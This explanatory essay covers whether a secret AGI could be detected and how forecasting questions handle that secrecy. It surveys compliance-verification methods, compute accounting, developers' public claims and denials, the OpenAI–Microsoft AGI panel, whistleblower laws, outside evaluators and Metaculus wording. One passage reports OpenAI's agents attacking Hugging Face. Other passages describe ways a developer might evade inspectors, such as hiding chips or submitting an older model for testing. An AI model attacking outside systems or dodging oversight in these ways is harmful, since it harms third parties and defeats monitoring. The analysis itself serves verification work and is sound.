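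Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying an agreement to restrict AI research. Eight concern covert projects, and Scher ranks these informally by priority, with whistleblowers first. He suggests secure and anonymous reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

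The next two methods on the list are spying on organisations that already look suspicious and searching for ones that nobody has suspected. Scher thinks AI research is harder to find than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips. The list also includes interviews, search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists have not established that polygraphs can reliably screen people. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but an unreliable test would also cast suspicion on innocent researchers.

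Unlike satellite images and sales records, an engineer who has worked with a secret model can describe what it does and perhaps prove it with documents. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective because they can test many kinds of claim, including claims about AI models. But the engineer has to be willing to talk, and may talk to an intelligence agency that tells nobody else.

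### What inspections would add

Governments and outside researchers can already use whistleblowers, spying and public records. Most of Scher's other methods would require cooperation from the organisations under inspection. He lists twelve methods for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, including full-time auditors like those the American nuclear regulator has kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors can learn a lot at a company that admits them, but they cannot visit a project that nobody has disclosed.

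An agreement could help with that problem by giving inspectors the right to visit suspicious sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so it is uncertain how well a similar rule for AI would work, especially if the suspected site was also a military headquarters.

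In July 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated how much a country could hide even under a strict agreement. The estimate appears in the covert-projects supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips and move almost all existing ones to data centres that both can inspect. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

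By one estimate, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence that China had broken the agreement, with a 20% chance that the true figure lies outside that range. The estimate assumes that China starts a competent effort a year before the agreement begins and that the United States enforces it competently.

The range is less reassuring when converted into chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so China could hide between 200,000 and 2.8 million of them. The hidden project in the scenario has about 500,000, somewhat fewer than Epoch's central estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

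Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains why the hidden share would be so small. Most AI chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors could trace most of the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. Alexander says the authors expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox put about 99% of AI compute in large data centres that countries could declare. Neither figure independently supports the estimate, since Alexander wrote some of the scenario and Rodriguez and Cox were summarising it.

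The authors say that substantial uncertainty remains, that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects, and that further research could improve the analysis a good deal. They distinguish between noticing the diversion at the beginning and finding the project later. They think it very likely that somebody would eventually find a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but they are less sure about this than about the rest of their argument.

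No such agreement exists, so the 1.4% is not an upper limit on what a secret project could use today. The estimate covers only chips that China would have to hide from inspectors. Without inspectors, a Chinese or American developer could train a secret model on every chip it has. The estimate also concerns what the American government would learn, and the public might learn less.

### A known building with an unknown system

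Even a perfect list of the world's data centres would not show what developers had built inside them. In November 2025 Epoch was publishing pictures of the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon was building for Anthropic, and expected it to pass one gigawatt in January. When Anthropic's staff began to use Claude Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, an analyst could not have told from the buildings in New Carlisle that the company had a much better model. The roofs and cooling towers look the same whatever model the chips are running, including an AGI.

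Inspectors could learn more by checking what the chips did. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its work and inspectors verify enough of it to show that no large training run could fit into the unverified chip time. For example, 100,000 chips running for 30 days provide 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify how the data centre used 70 million of these, it has at most 2 million left for anything else, which is too few for a secret training run that needs 10 million.

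Inspectors might verify the register by rerunning part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but no such data centre exists yet. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods in their report need years of research before anyone can use them, although physical inspections could often replace the missing technology. Compute accounting also limits only the amount of training. If a new method let a developer build an AGI with a permitted amount, even a completely accurate register would not reveal it.

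Outsiders can test a released model, but they may not know that an internal one exists. Scher and Thiergart say many agreements would require monitoring every running copy of a model, and that this is difficult because inspectors would have to know about all of them. A developer that agreed to tests could also submit an older model, so inspectors would have to check that they had the right one.

The companies that seem most likely to build AGI first already have enormous, well-known sites. If one of them built an AGI there and kept it secret, satellite pictures, electricity records and chip sales would show almost nothing new. Only people who knew about the system, or the effects of using it, could reveal it. For a forecast of AGI, this problem matters more than the risk that analysts will miss a data centre.

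### If AGI needs less compute

Physical traces will also become less useful if developers find ways to build the same system with fewer chips. Suppose an AGI needs a million H100-equivalents in 2028, each using a kilowatt, and the number needed halves every year. The project's chips would need 1,000 megawatts in 2028, 125 megawatts in 2031 and about 31 megawatts in 2033. The 2033 figure is well below the 50 to 100 megawatts at which data centres become easy to recognise from space.

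As chips become more efficient, satellite analysts will also have to find smaller sites to notice the same amount of compute. A 100-megawatt supply can power 100,000 H100-equivalents at a kilowatt each. The figures that Berg and Ho used for the end of 2027 imply about 270 watts each, so the same supply could support about 365,000.

Alexander thinks any agreement between countries that don't trust each other would eventually become impossible to enforce. If university-grade hardware could train a dangerous AI, anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers capable of it. He reports that the AI Futures Project estimates a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, assuming the agreement works. A single new method could shorten that time considerably, and the hidden project would have access to many because all AI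 research is public in the scenario.

Small projects are already hard to find at the research stage. Scher cites an analysis that found researchers had developed about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less compute than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden project would probably need more chips to confirm an important advance, and that would make it easier to notice.

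Falling compute requirements make later AGIs harder to find, but not necessarily the first one, which is usually the subject of a forecast. As the requirements fall, the developers with the most chips can build an AGI before anyone else, unless a smaller group has an idea they lack. For example, a small secret laboratory might build an AGI in 2033, but a company with a known gigawatt site could have built one in 2028.

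### Accidents

Some secrets come out because the system acts in the outside world. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely cause, according to OpenAI's August technical report and Fortune's coverage.

Accidents can expose even a carefully hidden project, because a developer cannot keep quiet about something it has not noticed. They can also reveal what a system is able to do, which a picture of its data centre cannot. But people who discover an accident may not be able to tell which system caused it. Hugging Face could tell that somebody had attacked it, but a less open developer might never have admitted that its own agents were responsible.

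Accidents are also more likely when many people use a system or when it has access to the internet. The leak about Mythos Preview came from Anthropic's publishing software while the company was preparing an announcement. A military laboratory that never planned an announcement would have no such files, and might keep its AGI on computers with no outside connection. The laboratory would lose some of the benefits of its AGI, but would be much less likely to expose itself by accident.

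### How the chances combine

A secret project that could be exposed in many ways is more likely to be found, but detection isn't certain. Suppose satellite analysts, chip investigators and informants each have a 40% chance of finding a secret state project before a forecast's deadline. If their chances are independent, the probability that all three miss it is about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

The searchers' chances of finding a project are probably not independent, because a small project is harder to find by any method. It needs a smaller building, fewer chips and fewer people who might talk. Suppose a project is equally likely to be large or small, and each searcher has a 70% chance of finding a large one and a 10% chance of finding a small one. Each searcher's average chance is still 40%, but all three will miss a large project 2.7% of the time and a small one 73% of the time, so the overall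 chance that they all miss it is 38%.

A forecaster who uses this result to estimate s, the concealment probability, also has to consider who finds the project. If half the discoveries stay inside a government, the public will learn about the project only 31% of the time. For that state project, s would be 69%, although somebody outside the project would probably know about it.

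## If a developer says it has AGI, or denies it, who can verify that?

When satellite pictures and chip sales don't show what a company has built, people can still ask the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said at different times that the company had AGI, that it didn't, and that it "basically" did. Nobody outside OpenAI could check any of these statements when he made them.

### "Achieved internally"

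On 18 September 2023 an anonymous Twitter account called Jimmy Apples posted that AGI had "been achieved internally", which readers took to mean at OpenAI. About a week later Altman wrote the same sentence on r/singularity, a Reddit forum about machines overtaking human intelligence. The Independent's *ChatGPT boss says he’s created human-level AI, then says he’s ‘just memeing’* reported that he soon edited the comment to say it was a joke. He added that "when AGI is achieved it will not be announced with a Reddit comment".

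Some people took the rumour seriously because Jimmy Apples seemed to have inside information. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, the account had predicted GPT-4's release date and had mentioned an OpenAI project called Gobi months before the press did. Jorterder (2023) called the account's owner a credible insider in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally*.

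A commenter who had looked into the record disagreed. Jimmy Apples deleted his posts every few months, so most of the evidence for his successes came from other people. The commenter also suspected a trick that sports fans use on Twitter, which presumably involves deleting wrong predictions. Someone could predict a model's release on each of the 30 days of a month, then delete the 29 wrong posts. Anyone who visited the account afterward would see only the correct prediction and, without the deleted posts, couldn't tell this person from a real insider.

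One prediction supporters counted as a success was that GPT-5 had finished training in October 2022 with 125 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The commenter refused to count it. The prediction now looks wrong, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released GPT-5 three years later. A determined supporter could still say that OpenAI trained an earlier GPT-5 and discarded it.

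The AGI rumour was even harder to test, because the post gave no definition of AGI, no name for the system and no date. Another LessWrong user asked how anyone could verify such a claim, and got no answer.

Hardly anyone now thinks OpenAI had an AGI in 2023, mainly because of what it released later rather than because of Altman's edit. GPT-6 Astra, which came out three years later, is far more capable than anything OpenAI sold in 2023, yet researchers still disagree about whether it is an AGI. If OpenAI had had an AGI all along, it would have had to hold back its best work for three years while its competitors caught up.

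### What a denial is worth

The rumour returned in January 2025. In *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, Nolan (2025) traced it to OpenAI employees, who had posted hints about new reasoning models, and to the writer Gwern Branwen, who had speculated that the company might have passed the point at which its models could take over AI research. Altman replied, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, wrote that many research problems remained unsolved.

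A company with a secret AGI would probably deny having it, so a denial is weak evidence. Suppose a company without an AGI always denies such rumours, and one with a secret AGI denies them 80% of the time and otherwise refuses to comment. Someone who put the chance of a secret AGI at 10% before the denial should lower it to 8.2% afterwards. If a company with a secret AGI would lie only 20% of the time, the chance falls to 2.2%. A denial is therefore stronger evidence when the company has a reputation for honesty. Brown's post added little, because he worked for the same company and would have had the same reasons to keep its secret.

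Claims of success can also mislead, because a company without an AGI may still gain from saying it has one. If a company with an AGI would announce it 60% of the time, and one without would make the same announcement 20% of the time, the announcement raises the chance that the company has an AGI from 10% to 25%, which is still far from confirmation.

Altman has since moved closer to claiming success. On the Big Technology Podcast, he proposed that people agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by", though he conceded that "we never defined that", Windows Central reported. Early in 2026 he told Forbes, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it," in a profile that Forbes India republished as *Sam Altman*. He later took the claim back, saying he meant it "as a spiritual statement, not a literal one," according to Gizmodo.

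Fortune published *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* in July 2026. Altman gave TIME an interview the next month, which appeared in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). Citing that interview, Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reported that Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would consider AGI before the end of the year. Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, thought the company was about 80% of the way there. Infobae pointed out that this was an internal estimate, since there is no scale for measuring such progress.

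According to the two interviews, OpenAI was "very close" to AGI in early 2026 but only 80% of the way there in August. The TIME forecast at least has a deadline, but it concerns a system that Altman himself would consider AGI, so he would be judging his own prediction.

### The panel that lasted six months

OpenAI briefly agreed to let outsiders check one kind of AGI claim. Its partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, long included a clause under which Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement, and OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI.

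Both companies had a financial stake in the panel's decision. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to want AGI verified, while Microsoft had a reason to oppose it, although Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI and would profit from its success. Given these interests, neither company could sensibly have let the other decide.

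The panel would have been of limited use for checking forecasts because it would act only after OpenAI declared AGI. It could not have exposed an AGI that OpenAI denied or never mentioned. In their announcement, the companies did not name the experts, explain how they would choose them, or promise to publish the panel's reasoning.

It also did not define AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report by The Information that under an earlier version of the contract, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition had not changed, but they did not publish it. If it still depended on profit, the panel might have approved a very lucrative system that could not do most human work, or rejected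 a real AGI that nobody yet knew how to sell.

While this agreement was in force, Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI. His remark was not a formal declaration, so it did not go to the panel. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Forbes that he did not think "we are anywhere close" to AGI, and that it was not for him or Altman to declare it. Like Altman, Nadella had an interest in the question, because Microsoft would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue until AGI was verified.

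The companies changed the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI will now pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison inferred from that phrase that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it had been removed. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) added that the panel no longer existed and that OpenAI had no formal duty to announce AGI. That seems right, because the payments no longer depend on anything a panel could decide. No public record shows that the panel ever considered a claim.

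Without the clause, neither company has a contractual reason to exaggerate or deny OpenAI's progress. But claiming AGI also has fewer consequences now. When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September, nothing he said could affect Microsoft's payments, and nobody had a duty to check it.

Microsoft might have known about a hidden system, because its research rights under the October agreement covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. A partner with such rights could learn of an AGI long before the public, but it would probably have to keep it secret and would also have commercial reasons to do so.

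### What an employee could prove

An employee who wanted to settle a forecast would have to show that the system existed, that it met the forecast's definition of AGI, and when it first met that definition. Internal messages could show that colleagues believed they had built an AGI, but colleagues can be mistaken or excited. Dated test results would be better evidence, particularly if several employees supplied them independently. Letting outsiders use the system would be the most convincing proof, but an employee could hardly arrange that without breaking the law and perhaps endangering people.

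*Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers* (Burga, 2024) reported on a letter in which current and former employees of the two companies argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. An employee who knew of a secret AGI could have the same problem, since building one without telling the public is not in itself a crime.

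California has since given some employees more protection through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and applies to developers of the most advanced models. The act protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and monthly updates on any investigation.

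An engineer who helped train an AGI but had no safety duties might not qualify for whistleblower protection. The law protects reports to officials and to certain people within the company, so an employee who went to a newspaper could not count on being protected. New York's similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has no whistleblower provisions. Kwon and Casper add that whistleblowers have to recognise a problem, understand why regulators would care about it, and accept the risk to their careers regardless of legal protections.

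### Letting outsiders test the system

Some organisations can test a model instead of relying on the company's description. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before OpenAI released it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests unreleased models. The Next Web reported the institute's findings on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI began to roll the model out.

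Both examples involved models that OpenAI was about to sell. A developer that wanted to hide an AGI would not submit it. Outsiders occasionally publish findings about a system that nobody can buy. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, at least some of which ran on an unreleased model, but the public already knew about the attack.

Evaluators with full access to an AGI might still be unable to confirm that it was one. METR's best-known measure is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Similarly, Astra's near-perfect score in one setup did not convince ARC Prize that it was an AGI. Evaluators can tell a forecast's judge what a system did in their tests, but the resolution criteria have to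 specify whether that is enough.

Evaluators also have reasons to be careful about what they publish. METR needs companies to let it test their next models. The AI Security Institute is part of a government that might want to keep an AGI secret for national security.

Placing outside evaluators inside the company could solve part of the access problem. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to accepting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Someone who worked in the building every day might hear about a model that nobody had submitted for testing.

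Regulators in other industries already have this kind of access. Inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants can see monitoring data in real time, as Kwon and Casper point out, and drug companies must send regulators detailed plans for a trial before it begins. But these regulators have legal powers, while the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI would be there at the companies' invitation.

How useful the promise is depends on its terms. If only a few teams knew about the newest system, as Kokotajlo expects, an evaluator with an ordinary employee's access would not learn about it. Evaluators would need to see every model in use, including those in restricted projects. To help anyone check a forecast, they would also need the right to publish their findings without the company's permission.

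Competitors could check each other's claims, since they have the skill and the computers to do it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) reported that the two companies' plan to test each other's models reached the contract stage before it collapsed, and considered this typical of the trouble with voluntary safety agreements.

A rival developer has a stake in the answer, so its findings are more believable when they go against its interests. If Anthropic tested an OpenAI system and confirmed that it was an AGI, people would have good reason to take the finding seriously, because Anthropic would gain little by admitting that a competitor had got there first. They should be more sceptical if Anthropic said the system was not an AGI.

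### What the law makes companies report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover models that a company uses internally. They are nearly identical on this point, though the RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027, as Mondaq reported. Large developers must publish an explanation of how they assess catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. About every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of those internal risks.

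The public therefore learns how a company says it assesses risk, and state officials learn something about what it found. Kwon and Casper emphasise that officials receive summaries, not the underlying test data, and neither law gives officials an independent way to check a summary's accuracy. A company willing to lie to journalists about an AGI might be more reluctant to lie to a regulator, but the regulator would struggle to catch the lie.

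The summaries also cover catastrophic risk rather than the arrival of AGI, which is what the forecasts predict. A company could accurately describe an AGI as a well-guarded research system that posed little danger. An official who read that description might not learn that the system matched capable humans at nearly all cognitive work.

Timing is another problem, because both laws require companies to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Internal models also have no release date, so they can change gradually. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although the company has judged each change too small to report. If the system became an AGI during those weeks, the official record might not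 show when.

Reports can also arrive after a forecast's deadline. If a company first had an AGI in mid-October 2029 and sent its next summary in January 2030, the regulator would know no more than the public at the end of 2029.

A confidential report would not let the public check a forecast, even if it were prompt, truthful and detailed. If California's officials knew by the end of 2029 that an AGI existed, the judge would still have no public evidence and would score Carla's 90% forecast as badly wrong. Telling state officials might slightly lower the concealment probability, because more people could leak the news. A dated report could also help correct the scores if the state released it years later.

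European rules have a similar gap, and lawyers could dispute whether they cover models used only inside a company. Kwon and Casper think that internal use generally falls under the EU's AI Act, because the Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Delaney and colleagues find the text less clear. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must send regulators detailed reports on a model's abilities when they place it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive reports of any serious incidents and a general description of the company's safety procedures.

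The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Officials could learn much more from these than from a summary. But they would have to know which company to ask, and they would have no sign of a system used only inside a company. The bill's main penalty, a ban on releasing models that do not comply, would also do little to deter a company that had no plans to release its AGI. Kwon and Casper conclude that such a company could break the rules for years unless an insider reported it. New York's law partly deals with this by making large developers register, although the register lists companies and not their models.

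Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which the Associated Press says covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies joined voluntarily, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. An auditor might well discover a hidden system, but would normally report it to the company's directors, who might already know about it.

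### Publishing what internal models can do

In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo says AI companies should publish the scores of their best internal systems, including unreleased ones. The public could then watch the most capable models improve without waiting for a product, a leak or an accident.

The obvious objection to publishing scores is that foreign governments would learn how far ahead an American company was and which company was most worth stealing from. Rivals might also work faster. Kokotajlo replies that rivals will go about as fast as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out for itself. If he is right, secrecy would mostly keep the information from people who might notice a danger.

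His reply answers the worry about racing better than the one about theft, since a spy agency may know that several companies have good models without knowing which is best. But outsiders can learn little from a test score about how a company built its system, so a company could publish its scores and still guard its weights and training methods. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb could work, yet the Soviet Union took four more years to test one, even with Fuchs's help.

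Delaney and colleagues suggest a format that makes this division easier. They want a developer to write a risk report whenever it starts to use a substantially more capable model internally, and to focus on its most capable or riskiest model. The report would examine the means, motive and opportunity for both harmful actions by the AI itself and misuse by employees.

The means in the first case include the model's scores on tests of general ability, software engineering and AI research, and measurements of how much it contributes to the company's research. Forecasters would find these useful, and Delaney and colleagues consider this part of the report suitable for a public summary. The company would give regulators details of how it guards against its own staff in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use them as a guide.

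Regular publication could shorten the time between developing a capability and disclosing it. If a company honestly published its best internal scores every three months, a new capability would stay hidden for an average of about six weeks. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in a given year, the chance that an undisclosed AGI existed on New Year's Day would be about 1.25%, compared with 5% if disclosure took six months.

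That result depends on honesty. A company determined to hide an AGI could leave it out of its report, and a secret state project would not publish a report at all. Delaney and colleagues also recommend more than current laws require, so companies can ignore the parts they dislike. The reports would be most useful if embedded evaluators could compare them with the models in use and tell the public when something was missing.

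The table compares the possible verifiers.

| Verifier | What it can see | Whether it can tell the public | Its stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything | Yes, when it chooses | Revenue, investment and its lead over rivals |
| OpenAI–Microsoft expert panel, October 2025 to April 2026 | Evidence for a claim that OpenAI had formally declared | The companies never said | Members unknown; both companies had money at stake |
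| Employees | Their own team's work, and sometimes more | Yes, but at some risk; California protects certain reports to officials | Jobs, shares and sometimes grievances |
| METR and the UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers submit, usually close to release | Often, though usually after release | METR needs continued access; the Institute belongs to a government |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly every internal model, depending on the terms | Depends on the terms | They need the company's continued cooperation |
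| A rival developer | Whatever a contract allows | Depends on the contract | Direct competition |
| California and New York regulators | Summaries of risks from internal use | The summaries are confidential | Little direct stake |
| EU regulators | General safety procedures for internal models; detailed reports on marketed ones | Mostly not | Little direct stake |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company's internal controls | No legal duty to do so | They work with the company they audit |

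## How do forecasters word their questions to get around secrecy?

The judge of a forecast can't rely on developers, employees or regulators to reveal an AGI before the deadline. Many forecasters therefore ask about something the public can see, such as an announcement, a demonstration or a product on sale. A secret AGI can't make the recorded answer wrong, because the question is no longer whether an AGI exists.

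### Metaculus's two questions

The best-known examples are two questions that have been open since 2020 on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. One asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and the other asks the same about the first "general" AI system.

A weakly general system has to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass, according to the criteria in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). It must:

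- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots that can pass as human
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
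- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The tests for a general system are much harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* lets users bet play money on the answer, using tests copied from Metaculus. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask questions designed to unmask it. It must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, when given suitable robot hardware and written instructions. It must average 90% on a large set of questions from many fields, with at least 75% in each. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

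Both questions require a single system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on a test problem, so four specialised programs bundled together would not qualify.

For a weakly general system, the evidence can be a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that the system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The rules for a general system also let a similar committee decide without a demonstration or developer statement, which could matter if a newspaper exposed a system and its owner refused to comment.

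The answer to either question is the date when the system and its capabilities are first described "in a talk, press release, paper, or other report available to the general public". It doesn't depend on when the system was created or when the judges make their decision. If a paper describes a system in May and the experts take until December to agree that it qualifies, the answer is May. If GPT-4 had met the criteria, the answer would have been March 2023, even though OpenAI finished training it in August 2022.

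### "Publicly known of" and "publicly announced"

Metaculus originally titled its easier question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* By March 2023, it had changed "Artificial General Intelligence" to "weakly general AI" and "publicly known of" to "publicly announced". Its harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), still has "publicly known of" in its web address.

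If an AGI leaked, a newspaper's exposé should still set the date for the easier question, provided that the evidence satisfies the judges. Metaculus left that question's tests and date rule unchanged, and the rule allows any report that the public can read. The new wording could still make a difference, because an announcement normally comes from the developer and a strict reader might think that an exposé doesn't count.

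In the second half of 2026, Metaculus's forecast for the announcement of a weakly general system had a median of 3 September 2027, and its middle half ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. About 1,800 forecasters contributed. The forecast for a general system, from about 1,900 forecasters, had a median of 8 November 2030, and its middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

These medians have changed a lot. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for the weakly general system, compared with October 2042 about a year earlier and 2050 in early 2020. January 2026 passed without an announcement that settled the question. The median for the general system was July 2032 as recently as August 2025.

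Readers can easily miss what the dates refer to. The Decoder's article correctly says forecasters expected a public announcement of weak AGI, but its headline mentions neither the announcement nor the word "weak". Metaculus sometimes lists the harder question under the short title "Date of Artificial General Intelligence", which sounds like the date AGI will first exist.

### Claims, declarations and a panel's opinion

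Some questions don't require any test of the technology. *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (RyanBeck, 2024) asked Metaculus forecasters only whether a lab would make that claim. By November 2025, 371 people had forecast, and the community put the chance at 1%. Metaculus's version of the question for an AI forecasting tournament resolved no.

That result shows that no major lab made a qualifying claim in 2025. It would have been the same if a lab had built an AGI and kept quiet, or if every lab had been decades away from building one. The same question about 2026 might have caused more argument, because the judge would have had to decide whether OpenAI leaders' loose remarks about AGI that year counted as a claim.

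*Will any national government publicly declare…* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025) gets around secrecy by asking whether a government will announce, by the end of July 2026, that its own country has achieved AGI. The official must speak for the government, use the term "AGI" or "Artificial General Intelligence", and credit an organisation in the official's own country. Saying "This could be AGI" doesn't count, and neither does a French official's statement that the United States has built AGI. The deadline applies to the date of the statement, even if the official says the system has been working for years.

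RAND tells forecasters to consider political incentives as well as technical progress, and says that experts need not agree with the declaration. This makes the question easy to resolve, but a 2% forecast might mean that AGI is far away or that governments have little reason to announce it.

Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* required that someone create an AGI and that someone announce it before 1 January 2026, so a secret AGI would not be enough for a yes. The judge still had to assess the system, because a false claim would not be enough either.

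The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the institute's panel agrees that it exists. The institute regularly surveys this panel, which consists of AI experts and of superforecasters with strong records on shorter-term questions. To qualify as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation and be "commercially available".

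The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it did, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the question requires commercial availability, the forecast includes the whole release gap, not just the disclosure gap. If a company announced an AGI but used it only for its own research, the panel could not yet count it, even if every member believed the announcement.

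A forecast about a panel's opinion is also easy to misreport. In another survey, the institute asked members to estimate what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, but its report presented the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. After readers objected, the institute changed the report to match the question.

### Asking about the capability itself

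Forecasters can also keep asking about what AI can do and accept that the answer may be hard to find. Grace's surveys of AI researchers, for example, include the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", so respondents shouldn't add years for companies to buy the machines and reorganise their work.

This wording doesn't require the public to know about the capability. But a capability could be feasible before anybody builds it, so the answer may be a date earlier than AGI's arrival. A survey collects beliefs and has no procedure for recording an outcome, so someone would have to date the capability afterward, as judges did for the poker milestone.

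*AI 2027* concentrates on what happens inside companies. It describes coding and research agents that begin to transform their professions "out of public focus". A forecast published with the scenario estimates when the leading AI company will internally develop a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The scenario's fictional company has one in March 2027 but doesn't announce that it has achieved AGI until July, when it releases a smaller version of the same system.

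Four months is within the three-to-nine-month gap that Kokotajlo guessed. A question about when a company first had a superhuman coder internally would resolve correctly, to March 2027, only if the company later gave an honest date. Otherwise, the judge could not tell a March arrival from a June one.

### Asking about the secret

A few questions are directly about concealment. Manifold's *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025…* began with the Jimmy Apples rumour. It would resolve yes only if the public learned by the end of 2025 that a major lab had believed, before October 2023, that it had an AGI. The market price was 5% in April 2025, though a user had earlier bought "yes" shares at about 30%.

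The question is about belief, so nobody has to establish that the system was an AGI. Users still had to ask whose belief counted, and one suggested the lab's leadership. Another bet on yes partly because some people already considered GPT to be AGI.

The 5% price combined two judgements. One user could reach it by giving a 10% chance that a lab had believed it had AGI and a 50% chance that this would come out in time. Another could reach it by reversing the two numbers. The two users would disagree greatly about what had happened in 2023 but would have no reason to bet against each other.

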